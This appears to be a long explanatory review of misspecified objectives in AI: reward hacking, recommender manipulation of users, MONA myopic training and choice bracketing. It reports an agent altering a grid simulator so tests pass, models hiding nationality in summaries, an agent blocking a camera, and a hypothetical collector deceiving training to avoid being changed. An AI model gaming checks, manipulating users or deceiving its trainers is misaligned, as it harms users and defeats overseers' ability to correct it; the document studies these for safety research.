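Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

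In the model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1), which tests measure, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which nobody can measure. If some effort on both is worthwhile, the best rate of pay per unit of measured performance is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the teacher's personal cost of extra effort on each task rises with effort on that task. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The teacher's risk aversion is r, and σ₁² is the amount of random variation in the test scores.

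Suppose the tests are perfectly accurate (σ₁² = 0), B₁ = B₂ = 10 and C₂₂ = 1. If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best rate is 10. If they compete for the teacher's energy, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate falls to 5. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, with C₁₂ = −0.5, it rises to 15.

Sometimes the best bonus rate for measured performance is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a client who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care and attention to detail. The job is worthless without care, and the builder can shift effort freely between the two. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from care, so a fixed wage is best, even if the builder does not mind risk.

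*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI alignment, but the parallel is limited. A fixed wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. This assumption does not hold for an optimiser whose only objective is the proxy. Halving all its rewards does not change its behaviour, because the same action still has the highest total.

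### When the argument does not apply

The proof of Theorem 1 requires attributes to compete for resources. If lowering an unmentioned attribute frees nothing that the optimiser can use, the optimiser has no reason to lower it. The reading service receives no reward for trust, but trusting users click more, so a service with a long enough horizon maintains their trust. Similarly, in the multitask model, strong pay for the measured task benefits the unmeasured one when C₁₂ is negative. These connections protect an attribute only to the extent that it contributes to what is rewarded. The neighbour's reputation brings in no clicks, so the service has no such reason to protect it.

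The harm also depends on how far optimisation goes. The platform's users are better off at every proxy value in the table between 2 and 14. Gao and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall in an experiment summarised in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). Stronger optimisation of a learned reward first improved performance, as measured by a more trusted standard, and then reduced it.

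Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make limited optimisation precise. Their agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀)

P₀ is a baseline that uses no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants, and D measures how far P departs from it. λ sets the optimisation pressure. Unlike the pure optimiser, this agent responds to weaker rewards, because halving λ keeps it closer to the baseline. Marklund and colleagues prove that even if the designer can convey very little information about what matters, some proxy and some positive λ give a better expected result than the baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and it requires only that some of the baseline policies may turn out better than others. However, a designer who sees only the proxy cannot tell which values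 of λ are suitable.

They also argue that without such a limit a sufficiently capable agent tends towards catastrophe. They imagine a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, two changes that an incompetent agent could not make.

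Their theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the true objective for full optimisation to be safe. This minimum grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable, since the designer must then specify many alternatives. Its size depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose true rewards run from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the average score from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half the standard deviation, is about 0.01. If even the most achievable outcome is available in only one in a million environments, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The paper's prohibitive figure depends on the assumptions that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a safe plan might list millions or billions of them. The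 theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others, which makes the designer's task harder than it would usually be.

All these results assume a fixed objective. If the platform's designers replaced the proxy when it reached 10, the later losses would not occur. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when continually updating the objective can prevent catastrophe.

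### Complete lists with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that including every attribute people value in an objective may not be enough. They study proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant agent counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives enough weight to the number of meals, it can still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

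In the platform example, even a badly mistaken weight on C and D can be much better than none. Suppose the proxy counts A and B fully and gives C and D a weight of w each. At w = 1/7, the optimum is (7, 7, 1, 1), where welfare is 16, the same as at the start. Any smaller weight leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Welfare ends at about 15.5 when w = 0.1 and about 16.6 when w = 0.2.

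Including every attribute in the proxy also guarantees that the final state lies on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute could be higher without another being lower. Omitting attributes removes this guarantee. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible attributes are bounded, some proxy that includes every attribute pushes welfare to a given level or below if and only if the frontier contains a point with welfare that low. They stress that this shows only that harmful proxies exist. Their model does not address how often training would produce one.

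### Limiting impact and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the optimiser hold every unmentioned attribute constant. If the proxy equals welfare with those attributes fixed at their present values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in welfare. The platform could then move safely from (1, 1, 5, 5), which leaves resources unused, to (5, 5, 5, 5). From (1, 1, 7, 7) it could not improve, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units available and the other 2 are already divided in the best way between revenue and engagement quality. The remedy also assumes that the optimiser can avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed. Algorithms that penalise side effects try to approximate this.

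A less demanding safeguard is to set a minimum level for particular attributes. If diversity and well-being must each be at least 3, maximising A + B ends at (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), with welfare of 18.8 instead of 14.1. But diversity and well-being both fall to exactly 3. Laufer and colleagues warn that this is typical of values treated as constraints. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats will tend to build the smallest number allowed. The designer must also be able to measure an attribute to enforce a minimum.

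The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. This fails if the optimiser can destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, because the only safe course is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which changes each attribute no more than its gain in the proxy requires. They also assume that welfare shows diminishing returns and that resource costs do not fall as attributes increase. They prove that if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small enough increase in the proxy also increases welfare. The designer can then recalculate the sensitivities, choose a new proxy and repeat.

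Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), this means optimising revenue and engagement quality until all four sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), then stopping. The designers must check often enough to keep up with the optimisation. If they checked only after the proxy had passed 14, welfare would already be below its starting level. They must also be able to replace the objective or switch the system off.

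Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible state. In the platform example, trading diversity for revenue leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trading well-being for engagement quality gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

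Neth objects that calculating sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and welfare itself, and that the designers used a proxy because they lacked those measurements. Neth suggests a more modest approach called "chill optimization", which is to maximise the best available proxy, stop when welfare starts to fall, and try to build a better proxy. This does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, but it requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse.

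Even that can be hard to know. Welfare may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimiser, such as a natural disaster, and the optimiser's own effects may take time to appear. If changes in the ranking took a month to affect community well-being, the platform's surveys would still show improvement after the platform had passed the peak.

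## Why a longer horizon can make a narrow objective more harmful

A reading service that maximises clicks over a long horizon treats its users well because clickbait reduces later clicks. But some harms never reduce the reward, so a longer horizon gives an optimiser no reason to avoid them and can even make it switch to actions that cause them.

### A service that can hook its users

Suppose the service can now also "hook" trusting users with a habit-forming feed that keeps them reading late into the night. A hook earns 2.5 clicks a day, and the user stays trusting. The daily effect on the user is +1 for a good article, −1 for clickbait, −2 for a hook and 0 for a day spent repairing trust.

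Hooking earns more than serving at every discount factor, because it brings half a click more today and leaves the user in the same mood tomorrow. That leaves a choice between hooking and pushing clickbait. Hooking for ever is worth 2.5/(1−γ) and pushing for ever is worth 3 + γ/(1−γ), so hooking is better when

2.5 > 3 − 2γ

or γ > 1/4.

| Policy, starting with a trusting user | Discounted clicks, γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.9 | Effect on the user over ten days |
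|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve every day | 2 | 2.7 | 20 | +10 |
| Push every day | 3 | 3.3 | 12 | −10 |
| Hook every day | 2.5 | 3.3 | 25 | −20 |

A click-maximising service pushes when its discount factor γ is below 1/4. When γ is higher, it hooks the user instead, which doubles the harm. If the service could not hook users, a γ above 1/2 was enough to make it serve good articles. Greater patience also hurts wary users, because once γ exceeds 0.4, the service gives up a day's click to repair their trust and then hooks them.

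Now add the user's welfare to the reward with a weight of 1. Serving a trusting user earns 2 + 1 = 3, pushing earns 3 − 1 = 2 and hooking earns 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Even a myopic service now serves. (With a wary user it is indifferent, since pushing and repairing both earn 0, but any γ above 0 makes it repair.)

When the service puts a smaller weight, w, on the user's welfare, the effect of a longer horizon depends on that weight. The service serves trusting users when w is above both 1/6 and 1/2 − γ. Serving overtakes hooking at w = 1/6, regardless of γ. It overtakes pushing at w = 1/2 − γ, a threshold that falls as γ rises. Raising γ past 1/4 turns a service that pushes into one that serves if w = 1/4, but into one that hooks if w = 0.

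*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a similar result in a more general model of recommendation. A platform that maximises engagement can substantially reduce its users' utility however far ahead it looks. The paper also tests a rule that takes utility into account by recommending a more diverse set of items. In a numerical example, the engagement lost under this rule fell from 10.6 per cent to 0.011 per cent as the platform became more patient. Patience did not correct the objective in this example, but it let the platform adopt a better one with almost no loss of engagement. The reading service, by contrast, loses a fifth of its clicks at any horizon when it moves from hooking to serving.

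*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) criticises current training of conversational systems for neglecting the long-term value of conversations, but warns that agents may prolong a dialogue by asking repetitive questions or pressing the user to stay. Competition can also make an app more addictive. In a constructed example in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), rival apps become more addictive, so a user who skips an app for a day becomes half as likely to open it the next day. The app's own best policy then becomes more addictive as well.

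### Gains from changing people

The hook increases reward from the first day. Other ways of influencing people reduce reward at first, so only a system with a long enough horizon would choose them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob hates them at first, so the first exposure gives a reward of −100, but it also makes him a believer, so each later exposure gives +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of the satisfaction Bob reports at each step therefore converts him whenever its horizon is longer than two steps.

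The paper proves a general version for a person whose preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before it, then influencing the person is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon. This is because the extra reward keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds any reward the system gave up to cause the change.

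Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons reduce or create incentives to influence people, and Carroll and colleagues show how both views can be right. A longer horizon lets a system learn forms of influence that take many steps, and it leaves time for later rewards to make up for a change that lowers reward at first. It also lets the system take delayed losses into account, so a far-sighted system may give up clickbait. One kind of influence can involve any combination of these effects, so no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

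Bob's case also makes it harder to fix the problem by adding welfare to the reward. In the reading service example, a hook counts as bad for the user whatever the user comes to think of it. But once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he would give them the highest rating. If the system uses his initial preferences instead and he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for users whose preferences can change. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often can't act.

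*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that measured the effect of the horizon on simulated users. The users' tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see, and some tastes make users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The team trained myopic and far-sighted recommenders, then scored the items they chose by the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The team also trained versions of the recommenders with all three scores in their objective.

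| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Looking further ahead gave the worst total with the narrow objective and the best with the wider one. The wider objective's result is partly built in, since it maximises that total. The narrow objective's result is more informative. The far-sighted engagement maximiser shifted users towards tastes that made them easy to engage, and its recommendations were worthless by their original standards. The myopic version pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The team deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would increase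 engagement, so the experiment does not show how often real recommenders face such a setting.

Similar behaviour appeared in tests that used other methods. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that the standard Q-learning algorithm consistently polarised simulated users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, extended the work to language models and found that they learned to single out users open to manipulation, even when only 2 per cent of users were.

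Evidence from real people is more indirect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which a platform temporarily promoted reminder videos to some users late at night. The recommender learned from their responses, and the extra engagement outlasted the campaign. A recommender's past choices can therefore shape what users do later, but the experiment does not show a system changing people's preferences because doing so helps it meet its objective.

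### Incentives that γ = 0 does not hide

If far-sighted systems gain from changing people, an obvious precaution is to make the system myopic. This can fail even on its own terms.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their scores by changing the people or data they will encounter later. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away the users who are hard to predict. A myopic learner should ignore this opportunity because the benefit comes later, so the paper describes the incentive as present but "hidden" from the learner.

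One experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. An agent trained with γ = 0 should always defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. Agents that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the extra points, so the outer loop tended to copy them. With large populations, the supposedly myopic agents often learned to cooperate.

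Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It estimated the value of each action from the rewards that had followed it, without observing its own previous move. An agent that cooperates usually cooperated last time too, and so scores 0, while one that keeps defecting scores −1/2. Cooperation therefore looked better in the short term than it was. A reading service that did not track its users' moods could make the same mistake. It would record 2 clicks a day when it served regularly and 1 when it pushed regularly, and might wrongly estimate that serving wins more clicks today.

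The accident would benefit users in that case, but a simulated news service showed the danger. Its articles increased users' interest in the same topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Adding an outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This happened only among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit their influence on users.

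Krueger and colleagues also tried "context swapping", which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's investments benefit another. This brought cooperation in the dilemma down to nearly the ordinary level in most settings but did not work well in the news simulation. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee that a system is myopic, because that depends on the whole training process, including how engineers select between versions.

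### Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

A purely myopic agent also has the faults of any short-horizon planner, such as promoting clickbait. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes keeping the short horizon and getting the foresight from elsewhere.

In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks need at least two steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff and may look harmless by itself. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that its measure of reward hacking rose with program size. The worst gap on this measure was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. More capable models hacked less on average. These results show that longer tasks offer more opportunities for hacking. They do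 not show that giving more weight to later rewards causes it, because the benchmark did not vary the discount factor.

Ordinary training maximises the sum in the Bellman equation. MONA keeps the immediate reward but replaces the value of the next state with a judgement:

ordinary training: r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

In MONA, an overseer (a person, a team or another AI system) estimates how useful each step the agent takes will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training then adjusts the agent using only the reward and approval for that step. Later rewards are never credited to earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a hack that would earn reward later unless the overseer approves of the preparation itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim. Under their assumptions,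 an agent in ordinary training has an incentive to control all future states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has that incentive only for the current step. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step.

Suppose an editor oversees the reading service and gives approval of +1 for serving and −1 for pushing or hooking. With trusting users, serving scores 3, pushing 2 and hooking 1.5, so a myopic service chooses serving. If the editor instead considers only future clicks, they give −2 for pushing, to reflect tomorrow's loss, and 0 for the other two. Hooking now scores 2.5, serving 2 and pushing 1, so the service hooks its users, just as a patient click-maximiser would. Hooking is harmful in a single step, and MONA relies on the overseer to notice it.

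The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both.

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then a solution that had to pass them. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests that made the second step easy. Its recorded reward was higher than MONA's, but its programs did worse on separate, thorough tests.
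- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the stated nationality, its score fell sharply. MONA's score did not.
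- **Moving boxes past a camera.** On a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees this. With a longer horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and score twice. With MONA it did not.

The less accurate the approval was in the box-moving task, the further ahead the agent itself had to plan to finish the job, but planning too far ahead made it hack again. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

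How the overseer forms its approval matters more than how accurate that approval is. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the review and scoring its decision. The agent learned to hack the task again by writing summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend basing approval on whether a plan looks good in advance. If the overseer carries out every step in the real world and rewards the results, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

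Under this restriction, an agent cannot learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer sees no merit in its first step. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder, and which an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned. They developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, when developers could still catch most hacks by monitoring.

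### The cost of a learned overseer

In the original box-moving experiments, the approval came from a known good policy. A practical system would have to learn from data what to approve. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval by training one classifier to predict whether a step belongs to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belongs to the hack, then using the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

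| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that the original team released. With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it rarely did anything useful.

Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations ran only once. Longer training might restore the agent's ability or bring back the hack. Learned approval may make the agent less capable, but it is too early to say how much of the poor performance comes from learned approval and how much from too little training.

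### The dispute over myopic training

Critics and defenders of this approach agree that training a myopic agent for a long task requires someone to judge each step by its likely long-term effects. The critics think this demands a lot of the overseer. In ordinary training, the editor of the reading service could wait to see whether the reader returns, but with myopic training the editor has to know in advance which articles bring readers back. An overseer that must foresee every useful step may need to be more capable than the agent it trains.

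Defenders reply that somebody must predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to grade one action. They would rather have an overseer whose judgement people trust make those predictions than the agent. This argument is convincing for effects that take decades, but weaker for effects that appear within a week, because people can easily wait for the outcome, which is better evidence than a forecast.

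The critics' next premise is mathematical. For any approval function M(s, a), there is a reward function that makes a far-sighted agent behave in the same way:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in s′)

In the reading service before the hook, with γ = 0.9, serving a trusting user was worth 20 and pushing was worth 19.2. If an editor gave these numbers as approval, the formula would return 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 for serving and 19.2 − 0.9 × 18 = 3 for pushing, which are the original clicks. A myopic agent maximising that approval would follow the same policy as a patient agent maximising those clicks, so the critics conclude that myopia by itself adds no safety.

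The algebra is right, but it doesn't show which kind of feedback people are likely to get wrong, and it changes the reward along with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues kept the feedback fixed and changed only the horizon, and the hacking disappeared. Their experiment with the frozen copy supports the critics on a narrower point, which is that the protection can disappear if the approval is calculated from outcomes.

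Critics infer from this equivalence that myopic training does not guarantee myopic reasoning. An agent graded on an overseer's long-range forecasts can score well by making long-range forecasts itself. Defenders mostly accept this but argue that mistakes in the training signal do less harm when training is myopic. If a reward function wrongly gives a huge reward in some distant state, a far-sighted agent will work towards that state from many steps away. Under myopic training, a mistaken approval reinforces only the step that received it, and a dangerous plan would need the overseer to approve every step.

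Critics answer that those approvals are not independent. An overseer who imagines how a plan will unfold may find the imagined result persuasive and approve all the steps that lead to it. Limiting the overseer's ability to foresee the details would prevent this, but would also make it harder to recognise useful plans. The disagreement depends largely on whether overseers can recognise good steps without being persuaded by bad plans. The loan task suggests that they can when the right procedure is easy to state, such as leaving out nationality. Neither side has comparable evidence for open-ended tasks.

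### How a myopically trained system might still act for the long term

The LessWrong post *IID vs Myopia* distinguishes "absolute" myopia, in which an agent considers only the immediate reward, from "episodic" myopia, in which it considers all rewards in the same training episode but none outside it.

*Non-myopia stories*, another forum post, lists ways a system trained in episodes might come to optimise for what happens after the episode. Its example is an AI system that is rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day.

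- **Simplicity.** "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11.59 pm today", and training may favour simpler goals.
- **Selection between versions.** If engineers train a hundred collectors and copy the 50 best over the 50 worst every 50 days, they favour collectors that invest in later days.
- **Forecasts in the feedback.** If a person rates a new software feature by how many customers it will attract, the system may learn to pursue customer growth.
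- **Imitation.** A language model that plays the part of a person may take on that person's long-term plans.
- **Deception.** A collector that cares only about blue stamps loses reward whenever it passes up a red one. If it came to care about the distant future, it might collect every colour during training to avoid being changed, and so earn more reward. Training could therefore strengthen its concern for the future.
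- **Trade.** Somebody might offer the collector stamps today in return for a payment tomorrow, which gives it a reason to make sure the money will be there.

A commenter on the post ranks simplicity as the most likely route and trade as the least likely, and the post's author finds that order reasonable. The direct evidence is mainly for selection between versions and comes from experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Their Q-learning runs also showed that a simple learner can act non-myopically without such selection. The other routes rest on arguments about what training might produce. Trade faces a further obstacle because training would tend to remove any form of it that lowered the day's reward.

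Even a completely myopic system can increase its reward by influencing the world. If it is rewarded for accurate forecasts, it can choose a forecast that makes itself come true, such as predicting a run on a bank, and collect the reward at the same step. In a comment on *IID vs Myopia*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that a safe myopic system would need a goal that concerns only its own output, not the output's effects on the world. Its designers would then have to find a way to train for that goal, since a short horizon does not produce it.

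## Single choices, whole policies and commitments

Narrow bracketing, which means judging each choice by itself, can lead to bad decisions even with a long horizon and a complete objective, as it did when the village council rejected both the pump and the pipe.

*Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (Fallucchi and Kaufmann, 2021) gives a precise version of Read and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad bracketing. A person picks X from one set of options and Y from another, and cares only about the total, X + Y. A broad bracketer picks the pair with the best total, while a narrow bracketer makes each choice as if the other were zero.

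### Two reasonable choices that combine badly

Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave 150 students two decisions and told them to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| (i) | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
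| (ii) | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| (ii) | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most students took the safe option for gains and the gamble for losses. The most common pair was A and D, which 73 per cent chose, and the least common was B and C, which 3 per cent chose. Yet A and D together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760, while B and C give the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, which is $10 better whether the student wins or loses. When the researchers showed 86 people the combined gambles, all chose B and C.

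Tversky and Kahneman explain each separate choice by the way people value money. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. A gain of $240 therefore feels worth more than 24 per cent of a gain of $1,000, which favours the sure gain. A loss of $750 hurts more than 75 per cent as much as a loss of $1,000, which favours the gamble. A person with these attitudes who combined the two choices before deciding would still take the extra $10, so the attitudes alone do not produce the bad result.

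### How common narrow bracketing is

The 1981 test can rule out broad bracketing but not narrow bracketing. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed three experiments that can rule out either. Students made five decisions, some of which had two parts on separate pages, and their payment depended on the sum of their choices in both parts. In one experiment, 99 students divided money between risky assets. In another, 102 divided money between two anonymous people. In the third, 101 bought imaginary apples and oranges, which the researchers exchanged for cash using a formula that rewarded variety.

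In one of the shopping decisions, a student had 30 tokens to spend where apples and oranges cost 3 each, and 24 tokens where apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2. A narrow bracketer buys 5 apples and 5 oranges with the 30 tokens, then 4 apples and 6 oranges with the 24. The total of 9 apples and 11 oranges is worth $15.96. A broad bracketer spends the 30 tokens on apples and the 24 on oranges, and gets 10 apples and 12 oranges, worth $17.56.

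Across the three experiments, 40 to 43 per cent of participants chose as a narrow bracketer would, and 0 to 16 per cent as a broad bracketer would, allowing for a couple of small errors. Since many people fitted neither pattern that closely, Ellis and Freeman also assigned each person to the pattern that described them best. They adjusted for how many sets of choices each pattern allows, because a pattern that allows more will fit more people by chance. On this measure, narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of participants, broad bracketing 13 per cent, and something in between 6 per cent.

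The share of broad bracketers ranged from 2 per cent in the task with risky assets to 27 per cent in the shopping task with fruit. Ellis and Freeman could not tell whether the shopping task was easier because it was more familiar, had one correct answer or involved no risk. In that task, narrow bracketers earned on average $1.34 less than broad bracketers on the two-part decisions.

Seeing all the information is not enough to make people combine it. In an online version of their experiment with 200 people, Ellis and Freeman told some participants to examine both parts first, and showed some of them the parts side by side. Neither change had a clear effect, and only two people bracketed broadly. Among participants who had to click to see each part, 28 looked at both before making their final choices, and 21 of those still bracketed narrowly.

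The size of the problem depends on the task. Rabin and Weizsäcker's 28 per cent came from repeating the 1981 gambles with real money. It is far below the original 73 per cent, but Tversky and Kahneman had also used real payoffs and found a pattern similar to their original one.

An observer who looks at one choice at a time can also misjudge a good decision. In the experiment on dividing money, the broad bracketers split one pot $14 to $2, which looks unfair by itself. They gave all $12 in the other pot to the person who received $2, so each person ended up with $14.

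### When bracketing does not matter, and when narrow is enough

Narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices if preferences are additive, which means that U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y) for every pair of options. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove, under some continuity assumptions, that this is the only case in which they do. For example, someone who will always do one more task for a dollar, and never for less, can decide about each task without considering the others. The values of the council's purchases are not additive, because the pump and the pipe are each useless without the other. The damage from building projects is not additive either if each does little harm alone but together they drain a wetland.

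The burden of work is rarely additive, because people get tired. Fallucchi and Kaufmann paid online workers to turn sequences of letters into numbers. Some chose between doing 15 sequences for a total of $6 and 30 sequences for a larger total. Others learned that they would do 15 sequences for $2 in any case, then chose between doing no more for an extra $4 and doing 15 more for a larger extra payment. Total work and pay were the same in both versions. In one scenario, workers who saw the totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 sequences, while those who saw only the extras wanted $2.07. The gap ranged from 13 to 28 per cent across scenarios.

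Saving mental effort is a weak reason to bracket narrowly in this experiment, where the workers needed only to add 15 to 15 and $2 to the payment on offer. It is a better reason when there are many choices, because twenty yes-or-no decisions have more than a million combinations, and a shopper or an investor may face thousands of decisions.

Camara's *Tractable Choice* makes this argument formal. Its theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that for some problems a solution is quick to check but impractically slow to find. Under this assumption, a person who always maximises expected utility, treats the different choices as interchangeable and decides in a reasonable time must behave exactly like a narrow bracketer. If the choices are not interchangeable, the person can take some interactions into account, but only a limited number.

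Someone with limited time whose goals involve many interactions may still do better by combining choices roughly than by bracketing narrowly with perfect consistency. Camara shows that for many such goals, quick methods can guarantee at least half of the best possible payoff. The resulting choices look irrational to an economist because they do not maximise the expected value of any utility function. Under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no quick method can both guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff and make choices that maximise the expected value of some utility function.

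### Choosing one action at a time

A reinforcement learning agent can choose one action at a time without bracketing narrowly, provided that it values the next state correctly. This follows from the principle of optimality, which the mathematician Richard Bellman formulated in the 1950s. Whatever the first action of an optimal policy, the remaining actions must be optimal from the state that the first one leads to. The value of the next state in the Bellman equation therefore already accounts for everything that might follow.

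Suppose the council votes on the pump in March and on the pipe in April, with no discounting. In April, a village that already owns a pump can pay 3 for the pipe and get water worth 10, so owning a pump is worth 7. The pump costs 3 in March, so buying it gives a net gain of 4, and the council buys it. The council can therefore vote on one item at a time and still get the water.

Comparing whole policies gives the same answer. The council has three sensible plans: buy nothing (0), buy only the pump (−3) or buy both (4). Listing them all is easy here, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of states, so algorithms usually work with state values instead.

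This method works only if the state records whether the village owns a pump and the forecast of the agent's own later behaviour is correct. The value of 7 assumes that the council will approve the pipe in April. If the council will refuse it, the pump is worth −3 in March.

### Plans that the planner abandons

People often plan to do something and then decide against it when the time comes. Suppose a person gives immediate outcomes their full weight and all later outcomes half. Tomorrow they could do a task that takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit the day after. Today, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future and get half weight, so the task is worth −3 + 5 = +2. Tomorrow, the effort will get full weight and the benefit still half, so the task will be worth −6 + 5 = −1. The person therefore plans today to do the task and tomorrow prefers not to, although they have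 learned nothing new.

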